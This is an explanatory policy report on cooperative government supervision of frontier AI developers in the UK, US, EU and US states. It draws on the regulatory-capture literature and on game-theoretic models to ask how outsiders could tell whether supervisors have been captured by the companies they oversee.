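# Detecting capture in cooperative supervision of frontier AI developers

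## What is cooperative supervision of AI developers, and who does it now?

Cooperative supervision is a form of government oversight in which officials stay in contact with a company, see information that the public does not, and press for changes mainly through advice and conversation. They hold penalties in reserve, and in some arrangements they have none. Bank examiners have long worked this way, and drug regulators often meet companies years before a medicine comes up for approval. Since 2023, governments have begun to work in a similar way with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

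Officials want contact with developers because the companies know things about their models that outsiders cannot find out. This contact also risks what scholars of regulation call capture, in which an industry, by its own efforts, steers its regulator away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. A supervisor who talks to a developer every week may become well informed or may become its ally, and it can be hard to tell from outside which has happened.

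### Access and discretion

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Wills for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, defines supervision by two elements. The first is access to non-public information outside the normal process of an investigation. Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more data when an answer does not satisfy them. The second is discretion over how to act on what they learn. They may offer informal guidance, require a change in practice, delay a launch or escalate to formal enforcement.

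Under fixed rules, the legislature decides in advance what a company must or must not do, and an inspector checks whether it complied. This suits fields where lawmakers already know what safe conduct looks like. In after-the-fact enforcement, an investigator reconstructs what happened once someone has broken the law or suffered harm. Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. An inspector can confirm that the test took place. A supervisor can ask for the transcripts, notice that the testers stopped after two days because of a launch date, and ask for another week of testing. A prosecutor may read the same transcripts a year later, after somebody has used the model to work on a weapon.

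Wills acknowledges that giving supervisors discretion carries risks. Companies may not know what compliance requires, officials may act arbitrarily or too zealously, and hackers may target a supervisor's files. Supervisors may also grow too deferential to an industry that can pay them far more than the government does. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

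Wills has in mind a strong version, in which a law would forbid developers to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports and pass good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require modifications or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Britain, the United States and the European Union have not enacted such a scheme. They have partial versions, some with close contact but no authority, and others with legal powers but rather little contact.

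### From early notice to release

Most of the contact happens shortly before a developer releases a new model. No statute sets the order of the steps, and they overlap in practice, but pre-deployment dialogue generally runs as follows.

Cooperative supervision starts when the developer tells the supervisor that a model is coming, roughly when, and what it expects the model to be able to do. The supervisor's staff then test the model themselves. These tests usually last a few weeks at most and focus on dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping with weapons. The staff learn more if the developer also gives them a version with its safeguards removed, or the company's own test results, than if they can only send queries to the finished product.

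The supervisor next shares its draft findings with the developer. A finding, as bank examiners use the word, is a written conclusion that a company's practice or product is deficient in some way. The developer can correct factual mistakes and ask the supervisor to leave out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It can also argue that a conclusion is too harsh, and outsiders seldom see that exchange. The developer then decides what to change. It may strengthen a filter, retrain the model, restrict who can use it, or do nothing. Finally, it releases the model, often with a line in the documentation about the government's tests.

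*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, published by OpenAI in September 2025, describes one such case. The US CAISI testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and used that access to learn how the system was built. The decisive testing came after release, when they found two security flaws and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, without an order from any official. Cooperation works best when the company wants the fix, as OpenAI did here, so the case tells us little about what happens when a fix would delay a launch.

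Both sides benefit. The supervisor gets evidence it could not buy, early warning of new abilities, and staff who understand the technology. Wills adds that this access could let a supervisor learn about systems that a developer uses internally and has never announced. The developer gets skilled testing, sometimes by people with classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, and some public credit for allowing it. It may also hope for less intrusive oversight, which Wills says companies can expect if they volunteer information and respond to concerns. The prospect of this reward encourages developers to be candid, but a supervisor can grant it too readily.

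### The supervisors at the end of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute is the oldest of these bodies. The British government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside its science and technology department, and renamed it in 2025. It has a large technical staff and tests models from the leading developers before and after release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no statutory power to demand a model, delay its release or fine anyone.

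Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that adopts the Trump administration's new term for AI. It too relies on agreements with companies. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as an independent division of the department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about that independence.

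A second American channel runs through the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks participating developers to hand it over for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Mingyan Liu objects, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had not published the framework when CBS News ran *White House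 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders had no text against which to judge how strictly the government applies its own tests.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest legal position. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, and to assess and reduce "systemic risk" if their models pose it. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet that threshold, so the first step of pre-deployment dialogue is a legal duty. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself (through access to the source code if necessary), and require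 a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, developers do not need a licence or the Office's approval before putting a model on sale.

Even with these powers, the Office presents its ordinary method as cooperation. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the Commission promises a collaborative, staged and proportionate approach. It encourages close informal cooperation while a developer is still training a model with systemic risk, so that compliance work does not delay the launch. The Act also allows the Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it formally demands information or corrective measures. If a developer offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter,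 and the procedure would be the same for a good settlement as for a soft one.

In the United States, the binding law comes from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes this approach as trusting companies to choose and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies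 check their claims. California's officials have no general right to test a model before release or to delay its release.

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office will assess developers and publish annual reports. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers.

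| Body | How it learns about a model | What it can do | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers agree to give access | Advise, warn, publish | No statutory powers |
| CAISSI (US) | Developers agree to give access | Advise, warn, publish | No power to compel developers |
| EU AI Office | Compulsory notice and documents; its own tests | Require changes or withdrawal; fine | AI Act, with fines since August 2026 |
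| California's emergency office and attorney general | Compulsory incident reports and risk summaries | Sue for penalties | SB 53, in force |
| New York's new office and attorney general | Compulsory incident reports | Assess and report publicly; sue for penalties | RAISE Act, from January 2027 |

Of Wills's two elements, the British and American centres have some access and almost no authority. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The EU's powers are now an exception, though they cover only the European market and the Office has had them for just four months. Rosenbacke and colleagues also note that bank supervision began by agreement among the banks and was made binding by statute only later. Voluntary testing of AI could follow the same path, but one precedent is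 weak evidence that it will.

### The White House accord

The newest arrangement is voluntary as well. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also goes by the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it; the White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text calls for four layers of control:

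- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives all these reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

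The accord gave no dates, but the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and settled some. The task force had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired its external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last item is worded more softly, with each company saying it "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the same January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

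Stan observes that the auditors have no deadline. Each developer also hires its own auditor, who reports to that developer's board, so the auditors are private evaluators, and the accord does not make them supervisors. The public part of the arrangement consists of the task force's meetings with the six firms.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards a self-regulatory standard but notes questions it leaves unanswered. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the administration announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

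### Duties and promises

A frontier developer that sells in Europe and California must therefore notify the Commission of its largest models, document them, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and answer the AI Office's formal questions. It takes part voluntarily in nearly everything that people usually mean by testing before release: British and American access to unreleased models, the 30-day window under the executive order, and the accord's auditors. No law requires it to continue with any of these.

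Some promises do become legally enforceable. SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework, but the attorney general can penalise the developer for not following it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has for years treated broken public promises about privacy as deception, and it could in principle do the same for a broken promise of a safety audit.

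The FTC is already using compulsory powers on two of the accord's signatories. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection probe that began over the summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, much the same information that a cooperative supervisor would hope to get through conversation. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A company under subpoena must produce what the agency is legally entitled to, but its lawyers have good reason to volunteer nothing more. Anthropic has said the probe could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

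## What is regulatory capture, and what counts as evidence of it?

Supervisors who work through conversation need to stay on good terms with the companies they oversee, and people have worried for more than a century that regulators will come to serve the companies they regulate. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". He expected the commission to lean further towards the railroads' view as it grew older. The letter influenced the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein, who in the 1950s wrote early academic accounts of agencies that served their industries. However,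 Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that Olney only made a prediction, and his letter does not show that it came true.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies want things only the state can give them, such as barriers against new competitors, and that a few companies with a great deal at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little. He therefore expected an industry to acquire regulation and have it "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. Many of his followers concluded that governments should abolish captured regulation.

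Stigler also thought that researchers could work out a policy's true purpose by looking at who gained from it. Roger Noll, another economist, pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so finding that a group gained doesn't show that the policy was meant to benefit them.

Carpenter and Moss wanted a stricter test for capture and a wider concept of it. Stigler described industries that sought regulation because it kept rivals out. Carpenter and Moss think companies now more often want to weaken rules or their enforcement, and they call this corrosive capture. A developer that persuaded a supervisor to soften a test report would be an example. A large developer that lobbied for safety rules its smaller rivals could not afford would be closer to the capture Stigler described.

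### Weak and strong capture

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation being consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest, in law or in application, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By this definition, neither a single lenient decision nor a policy that companies happen to like is enough to show capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Weak capture makes regulation less useful than it could be, while strong capture makes it so harmful that the public would be better off without it, or with a complete replacement. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this in a simple formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is strong when

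B − K − C < η

Suppose a testing programme has benefits of 10 and costs of 4, and is worth keeping if its net benefit is above zero. If capture destroys 2 units of value, the programme still has a net benefit of 4, so the capture is weak. If capture destroys 7, the programme does net harm, so the capture is strong. If the programme had benefits of only 5 and the same costs, a loss of 2 would make the capture strong, even though the industry had distorted the programme no more than in the weak case.

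Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies suffer from weak capture at worst, and that strong capture is rare. Their evidence comes mainly from established American agencies with legal powers. Voluntary testing of AI models may provide less benefit to begin with, because a supervisor that can only advise prevents less harm. If its name on a model's documentation also reassures customers who should be worried, even modest capture could leave the public worse off than no testing at all. Olney thought the railroad commission could reassure the public in a similar way.

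### Material and cultural capture

Material capture works through concrete benefits. A company may bribe an official, hold out the prospect of a well-paid job, or support a legislator who then puts pressure on the agency. Engstrom (2013) notes that some scholars now distinguish this from non-materialist, or cultural, capture. A culturally captured official may take nothing and sincerely want to serve the public, but has come to see the public interest much as the industry does.

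Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) uses the idea of cultural capture to help explain why American bank regulators relaxed so many rules in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. Many of them seem to have believed that freer markets would benefit everyone. Kwak describes three channels through which an industry can influence such beliefs.

**Identity.** Officials more readily accept the views of people they regard as members of their own group. In laboratory experiments, people sorted into groups on trivial grounds gave more money to members of their own group and trusted them more. Kwak also reports that when staff setting up the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company in 2010, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of them. The person, who worked for the company's regular bank regulator, replied, "No, I'm one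 of you."

**Status.** People defer to prestige even when it is irrelevant to the question. In one experiment, participants made better offers to players whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz. Before the 2008 crisis, finance had money, glamour, and Nobel laureates who argued for efficient markets. Officials who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had a reason to trust the people who could.

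**Relationships.** People dislike disappointing those they will meet again. One study found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if they often shared shifts. Industry usually has more chances than consumer groups to build such ties with regulators. In early 2011 Gary Gensler, then head of the US derivatives regulator, estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings.

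The experiments show that people in general respond to these pressures, but not that any particular bank regulator did. Kwak says it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In a later post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) wrote, "I completely concede the identification problem." Kwak still thinks it is a mistake to ignore cultural capture, since an agency that guards only against bribery leaves the other channels open. In the 2014 chapter, Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest where officials resemble the industry's staff and know them socially, where the industry has prestige or an appealing social purpose, and where the issues are too technical to settle easily on their merits.

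Carpenter and Moss accept that cultural capture exists, but as with any other kind of capture, they require that companies deliberately set out to shape officials' outlook. Kwak uses the term more loosely. A government tester might admire a developer's engineers and go easy on them, although the developer has done nothing to encourage it. On Carpenter and Moss's definition this tester is not captured, yet the public gets the same lenient report as it would from a captured one. An investigator therefore has to establish separately whether the tester's judgement has shifted and whether the company caused the shift.

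### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who claims capture has occurred should do three things: state what the public interest required, in terms that others could refute; show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a supervisor drafts a finding that a developer's safeguards against questions about biological weapons are inadequate. After two meetings between them, the published version says that the safeguards "could be stronger", and the model goes on sale on schedule. A critic who suspects capture needs a benchmark for judging the change. "The supervisor should have been stricter" is not enough, because no evidence could disprove it. Carpenter and Moss do not choose between rival theories of the public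 interest, such as the settled wishes of democratic majorities or the calculations of welfare economics. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter offers a more workable benchmark, the intent of laws passed by the legislature and upheld by the courts. The EU's AI Act provides one, since it obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risk. The British and American testing centres have no comparable statute to apply, so a critic would have to hold them to their own published criteria, where these exist.

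Even a contested decision with an obvious winner can fail at this first step. In the 1990s a customer sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card, which she said broke Californian law. During the case, the federal banking regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank's card business was based, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak criticizes the regulator but accepts that the rule had a plausible public benefit, because credit might be cheaper if banks did not have to follow fifty states' fee rules.

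The critic must next show a shift. The two versions of the finding help, but the critic must also rule out that the developer produced new test results that justified the change. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese notes that an industry's influence may simply correct a regulator who was about to impose costs far larger than the benefits. In that case, policy moves towards the industry and the public loses nothing.

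The third requirement, that industry action caused the shift, is usually the hardest to meet. Coglianese observes that outsiders can see lobbying but not influence, because seeing influence would require knowing what the regulator would have done without the lobbying. Carpenter and Moss do not accept a motive as a substitute for evidence of causation. Useful evidence would include the meeting notes, the developer's written objections, the testers' reactions and how the supervisor worded similar findings about other companies.

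Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real capture, but they think false accusations are far more common. They do not consider the third point fully proved even for their best American example, the former airline regulator that limited the entry of new carriers. Many writers on AI use a looser test. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, for example, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles about AI. Such a count can show how companies try to influence governments, but not how often they succeed.

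This standard is hard for outsiders to apply to AI supervision because the draft findings and meeting notes that could establish the third point are normally confidential. An outsider will therefore rarely be able to prove or disprove capture. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter sees promise in a US senator's proposal that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, should look for capture, because they have the investigative powers to trace industry influence, but doubts that they have the time.

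### Other reasons a decision may please industry

Carpenter (2013) argues in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that generations of researchers have found correlations between what industries wanted and what agencies did, but that few have ruled out other explanations.

Public and industry interests sometimes overlap. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers treated the decision as a favour to existing stations. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, a historical study by Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters tried to exert improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the decision. An investigator can therefore ask whether groups with no stake in the industry's profits took the same side. Decisions on which public and industry interests diverge are more informative.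 A supervisor and a developer both want instructions for making weapons kept out of a published report, so their agreement on this is poor evidence of capture. If they agree to launch a model on time with an important test unfinished, there is more reason to suspect capture.

An agency may also have good reasons to treat some companies better than others. A company with a long record of reliable test data might deserve a quicker review. If that is the real reason, a less well-connected company with an equally good record should get a quick review too.

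Mistakes and inertia can also help an industry by accident. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to the American cotton-dust standard once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because American institutions make any rule hard to change, or because the public supported it. Honest errors of judgement should sometimes hurt companies, so a long run of errors in their favour needs another explanation. This test is less useful for neglect, because inspections skipped out of laziness nearly always benefit the company. An investigator could instead check whether the agency also neglects work that the industry does not care about.

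Some supervisors, such as the British and American testing centres, cannot stop a release, so a launch that ignores their advice is weak evidence of capture. Their private advice is better evidence. If staff objected clearly and the developer released the model anyway, the supervisor lacked power. If they never raised a problem that their own tests had revealed, lack of power does not fully explain the silence. The EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. If it becomes firmer now, that would suggest that it previously lacked the means. Voluntary access makes it harder to tell lack of power from capture. A supervisor may soften a finding for fear that the developer will stop sharing its models, and on Carpenter and Moss's definition that is capture only if the developer meant to create the fear or exploited it.

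Lack of skill can produce the same decisions as capture. Moss and Carpenter report an analysis by the political scientist Nolan McCarty of regulators who need specialised information that only companies have. These regulators may favour industry even when they are doing their best for the public, and the result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. To test this explanation, an investigator could give the same evidence to independent experts. If they also miss the problem, it was probably hard to find. If the agency's own technical staff found it and a manager removed it from the report, lack of skill does not explain the decision.

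Pressure on a regulator may come from voters or elected officials as well as companies. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon disaster happened in 2010, became a standard example of capture. Some of its inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, as cultural capture would predict. But research by Christopher Carrigan, also cited by Moss and Carpenter, found that legislators and voters had pushed the agency in the industry's direction by giving it aims that were hard to reconcile. At the American mine safety agency, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond the industry's influence. If pressure from political leaders is the cause, policy should change when the leadership changes, even if contact with companies stays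 the same. An investigator must then ask who persuaded the politicians, because Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers an industry that captures the legislature.

### Measuring capture in individual inspectors

Most of this evidence concerns whole agencies, but Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied individual Australian nursing-home inspectors. They found three distinct forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the particular problems homes faced in meeting standards, and lacking toughness in attitude to enforcement. An inspector could be captured in one sense and not in another, so no single score would describe the inspector well.

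The revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and its industry, was related to the forms of capture in different ways. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have softer attitudes to enforcement. Hoping for a future job in the industry predicted identification and sympathy with it, but having worked there before did not. This fits the theory that officials favour potential employers, but it would also fit the reverse, that inspectors who already like the industry are more inclined to seek work there.

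Makkai and Braithwaite found that nursing-home inspectors' attitudes, job histories and career ambitions explained little about how tough their enforcement was. They concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a lasting trait of the person, and they criticised bans on hiring from or moving to the industry as a flawed remedy. Their findings suggest that a supervisor's CV or friendly manner should not be treated as proof of capture. However, the study covered one industry in one country, and nursing-home inspectors apply set standards. Supervisors of AI developers often have to decide for themselves what counts as safe enough, so their attitudes may affect their decisions more.

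The study also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. An agency could therefore become more lenient without any inspector changing their mind, and a survey of current staff would miss the people who had left.

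## Why can the same dialogue produce both cooperation and capture?

John Braithwaite, who co-wrote the nursing-home study, had already examined the problem at the level of the whole agency. In *Tripartism* (1991), he and the law professor Ian Ayres argued that the conditions that help an agency and a company learn to cooperate also help the company capture the agency. The usual remedies for capture therefore also weaken cooperation.

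### Conditions that favour both

In the 1980s Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian business regulators. Agencies relied more on persuasion than on prosecution if they oversaw few companies, if those companies belonged to a single industry, if the same inspectors kept meeting the same companies, and if many inspectors had a background in the industry. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) points out that theories of cooperation and of capture explain this pattern equally well. People who expect to meet again have a reason to treat each other fairly. They also have time to find out whether the other person would do an improper favour and keep quiet about it.

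Police corruption is more common in squads that deal with the same gambling or prostitution businesses year after year than among detectives who investigate burglaries and murders. Supervisors of frontier AI developers also talk repeatedly to the same people at a handful of companies, so they should expect both cooperation and capture.

Agencies have traditionally guarded against capture by rotating staff, and legislators by limiting officials' discretion or giving one agency several industries to oversee. Each of these measures also makes cooperation harder. A company has little reason to earn the trust of an inspector it will never see again. An inspector without discretion has to insist on the equipment named in the rule, even if the company has found a cheaper way to cut more pollution. And an agency that oversees the whole economy rarely deals with any one company.

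### The game between an agency and a company

The idea that repeated contact produces cooperation comes from game theory. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate. The company can comply with the purpose of the rules or evade them. The agency can be lenient about technicalities or strict about every rule.

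Scholz illustrated this with a polluting company. If both sides cooperate, the company adopts a better production process, which costs $2 million a year and removes 100 tons of sulphur. If the company evades while the agency is lenient, it spends $1 million and removes 50 tons. If it adopts the better process and the agency then also demands the legally required equipment, the cost rises to $4 million and the reduction to 125 tons. If the company evades and the agency is strict, the company spends $3 million and removes 75 tons. Whatever the other side does, the company saves $1 million by evading, and the agency gets another 25 tons removed by being strict. Yet if both follow these incentives, the company pays more than under cooperation and the air is dirtier.

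Repeated encounters can change the outcome. An agency using the strategy called tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the company's last move. A company that evades the rules can then expect strict enforcement next time, and one that returns to compliance can expect forgiveness. Scholz wanted enforcement that was "at once vengeful and forgiving", and concluded that it would work only if companies cared enough about future encounters to give up the short-term gains from evasion. Companies have more reason to give up those gains when they expect many more encounters.

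The strategy also requires an agency willing to retaliate. Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as a change in what the agency values. Lobbying leads officials to count the company's gains partly as their own, so they may no longer mind its cheating enough to retaliate.

### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are invented. They stand for whatever each side cares about, such as profit for the company and public safety for the agency.

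| | Agency is lenient | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | Company 3, agency 3 | Company 0, agency 4 |
| Company evades | Company 4, agency 0 | Company 1, agency 1 |

Suppose the company has been evading the rules and the agency has found out. If the agency is strict for one round, each side gets 1, and then both go back to cooperating. If it is lenient, the company keeps evading and the agency gets 0. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the agency's staff give to the next round compared with this one. Let *b* be a private benefit staff receive in each round they tolerate evasion. It could be a better chance of a job at the company, or the relief of not having to write an unwelcome report.

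Strictness gives the staff 1 now and 3 in the next round, which is worth 1 + 3*d*. If they put off the punishment for one round, they get *b* now and 1 in the next round, worth *b* + *d*. After that, both paths lead to the same payoffs. Staff therefore tolerate the evasion if *b* + *d* is greater than 1 + 3*d*, or

*b* > 1 + 2*d*

The threshold is the same for staff who would tolerate evasion forever. They become lenient for any benefit above 1 if *d* = 0, but only for a benefit above 2.8 if *d* = 0.9.

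An inspector who is about to move to another post has a *d* close to 0, while one who will deal with the company for years may have a *d* close to 0.9. Long contact therefore makes staff harder to win over, but it also gives the company more chances to raise *b*. A newcomer whom the company hardly knows might gain only 0.5 from leniency, and would stay firm even at *d* = 0. After three years of joint projects and hints about jobs, *b* might be 3, and the same inspector would give in even at *d* = 0.9. Rotating staff lowers both *b* and *d*. Whether it helps depends on whether *b* or 1 + 2*d* falls further, which is an empirical question.

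### Adding a third player

Ayres and Braithwaite propose to keep the long relationship and the discretion but to add a third player, a public interest group such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. They call this tripartism. The group would have three powers:

- It and all its members could see all the information that the agency has.
- It would have a seat at the table when the agency and the company negotiate.
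- It could sue or prosecute under the same law as the agency.

Most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines. Elected union safety representatives could accompany the inspector, receive the inspection report and pursue enforcement themselves if they thought the inspector had been too soft.

In the worked example, suppose the group prosecutes half of the evasions that staff tolerate. In each case it prosecutes, the company receives the same punishment as if the agency had acted, and the staff lose 2 because the case embarrasses them.

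| Weight on the next round | Benefit needed for leniency, agency alone | Benefit needed with the group |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0 | More than 1 | More than 3 |
| *d* = 0.9 | More than 2.8 | More than 4.8 |

In general, if the group prosecutes a share *q* of tolerated evasions and the staff lose *c* when exposed, the threshold is 1 + 2*d* + *qc*/(1 − *q*). Prosecution therefore raises the threshold only if the staff have something to lose when a group shows that they looked away.

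The group can also deter the company directly, even if the staff are fully captured. Evasion earns the company 4 if nobody acts and 1 if the group prosecutes, which averages 4 − 3*q* when the group prosecutes a share *q* of evasions. Compliance earns 3, so the company does better to comply if the group prosecutes more than a third of evasions.

A company could try to capture the group too, but any one group can go to court, so the company would have to win over every group as well as the agency. If each group took as much effort to win over as the agency, having three groups would quadruple the effort needed for capture. Ayres and Braithwaite also want groups to compete for the seat, and members to be able to replace representatives who sell out. They accept self-interested groups, suggesting that car rental companies could be good watchdogs for rules on car quality, and flour millers for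 a regulator that keeps wheat prices high.

One objection is that groups may be too aggressive. An organisation that raises money through conflict may want to punish a company even when it complies, and cooperation would then break down. Scholz later studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found that it was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the study measured involvement by the number of complaints per worker, and that poor enforcement may cause complaints. They think groups become aggressive because they are excluded. With the invented payoffs, a group that values outcomes as the agency does but cannot see whether the company complied always gains 1 from strictness. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the company complied, and 1 instead of 0 if it didn't. A group that can see the files can reward compliance with leniency, which gives the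 company a reason to comply.

Groups may also be too timid. Based on research on Australian workplaces, Ayres and Braithwaite accept that most safety representatives will not start enforcement action against their own employer, and they think groups probably need salaried lawyers. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their book, objects that they do not take the subtle and varied influence of interest groups seriously enough. If so, giving some of these groups legal powers may not bring regulation closer to the general welfare.

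The proposal has little evidence behind it so far. In 1991 Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it held. Braithwaite has since written on his personal website that regulation will be captured and corrupted by the power of money unless there is a third party. Neither the model nor the Australian study supports a claim that broad.

A third player in AI supervision would also have no legal powers, because it has the same powers as the regulator, and the British and American testing centres have none. A group admitted to their meetings could read the documents and embarrass the staff, but it would have nothing to enforce. Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, suggests that countries with weak regulators could pay private parties for successful prosecutions, but this also requires a law that the company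 has broken.

### What the game leaves out

The worked example assumed that the agency knew about the evasion and that the company would comply again after one penalty. In practice, regulators often depend on the company to tell them what it has done. Ayres and Braithwaite note that companies can deliberately complicate matters, conceal evidence or lie.

If contact is voluntary, the developer can also respond to a penalty by ending it. Suppose the agency gets 1 from a strict round and 0 in every later round, because the developer has stopped sharing its models. If the agency is lenient, its staff get *b* in every round, worth *b*/(1 − *d*) in total. They now tolerate evasion if *b* is greater than 1 − *d*. At *d* = 0 the threshold is still 1, but at *d* = 0.9 the developer's ability to end contact lowers it from 2.8 to 0.1. Staff who care most about the future are now the easiest to win over,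 because they lose the most if the developer ends contact. The British and American centres are close to this position.

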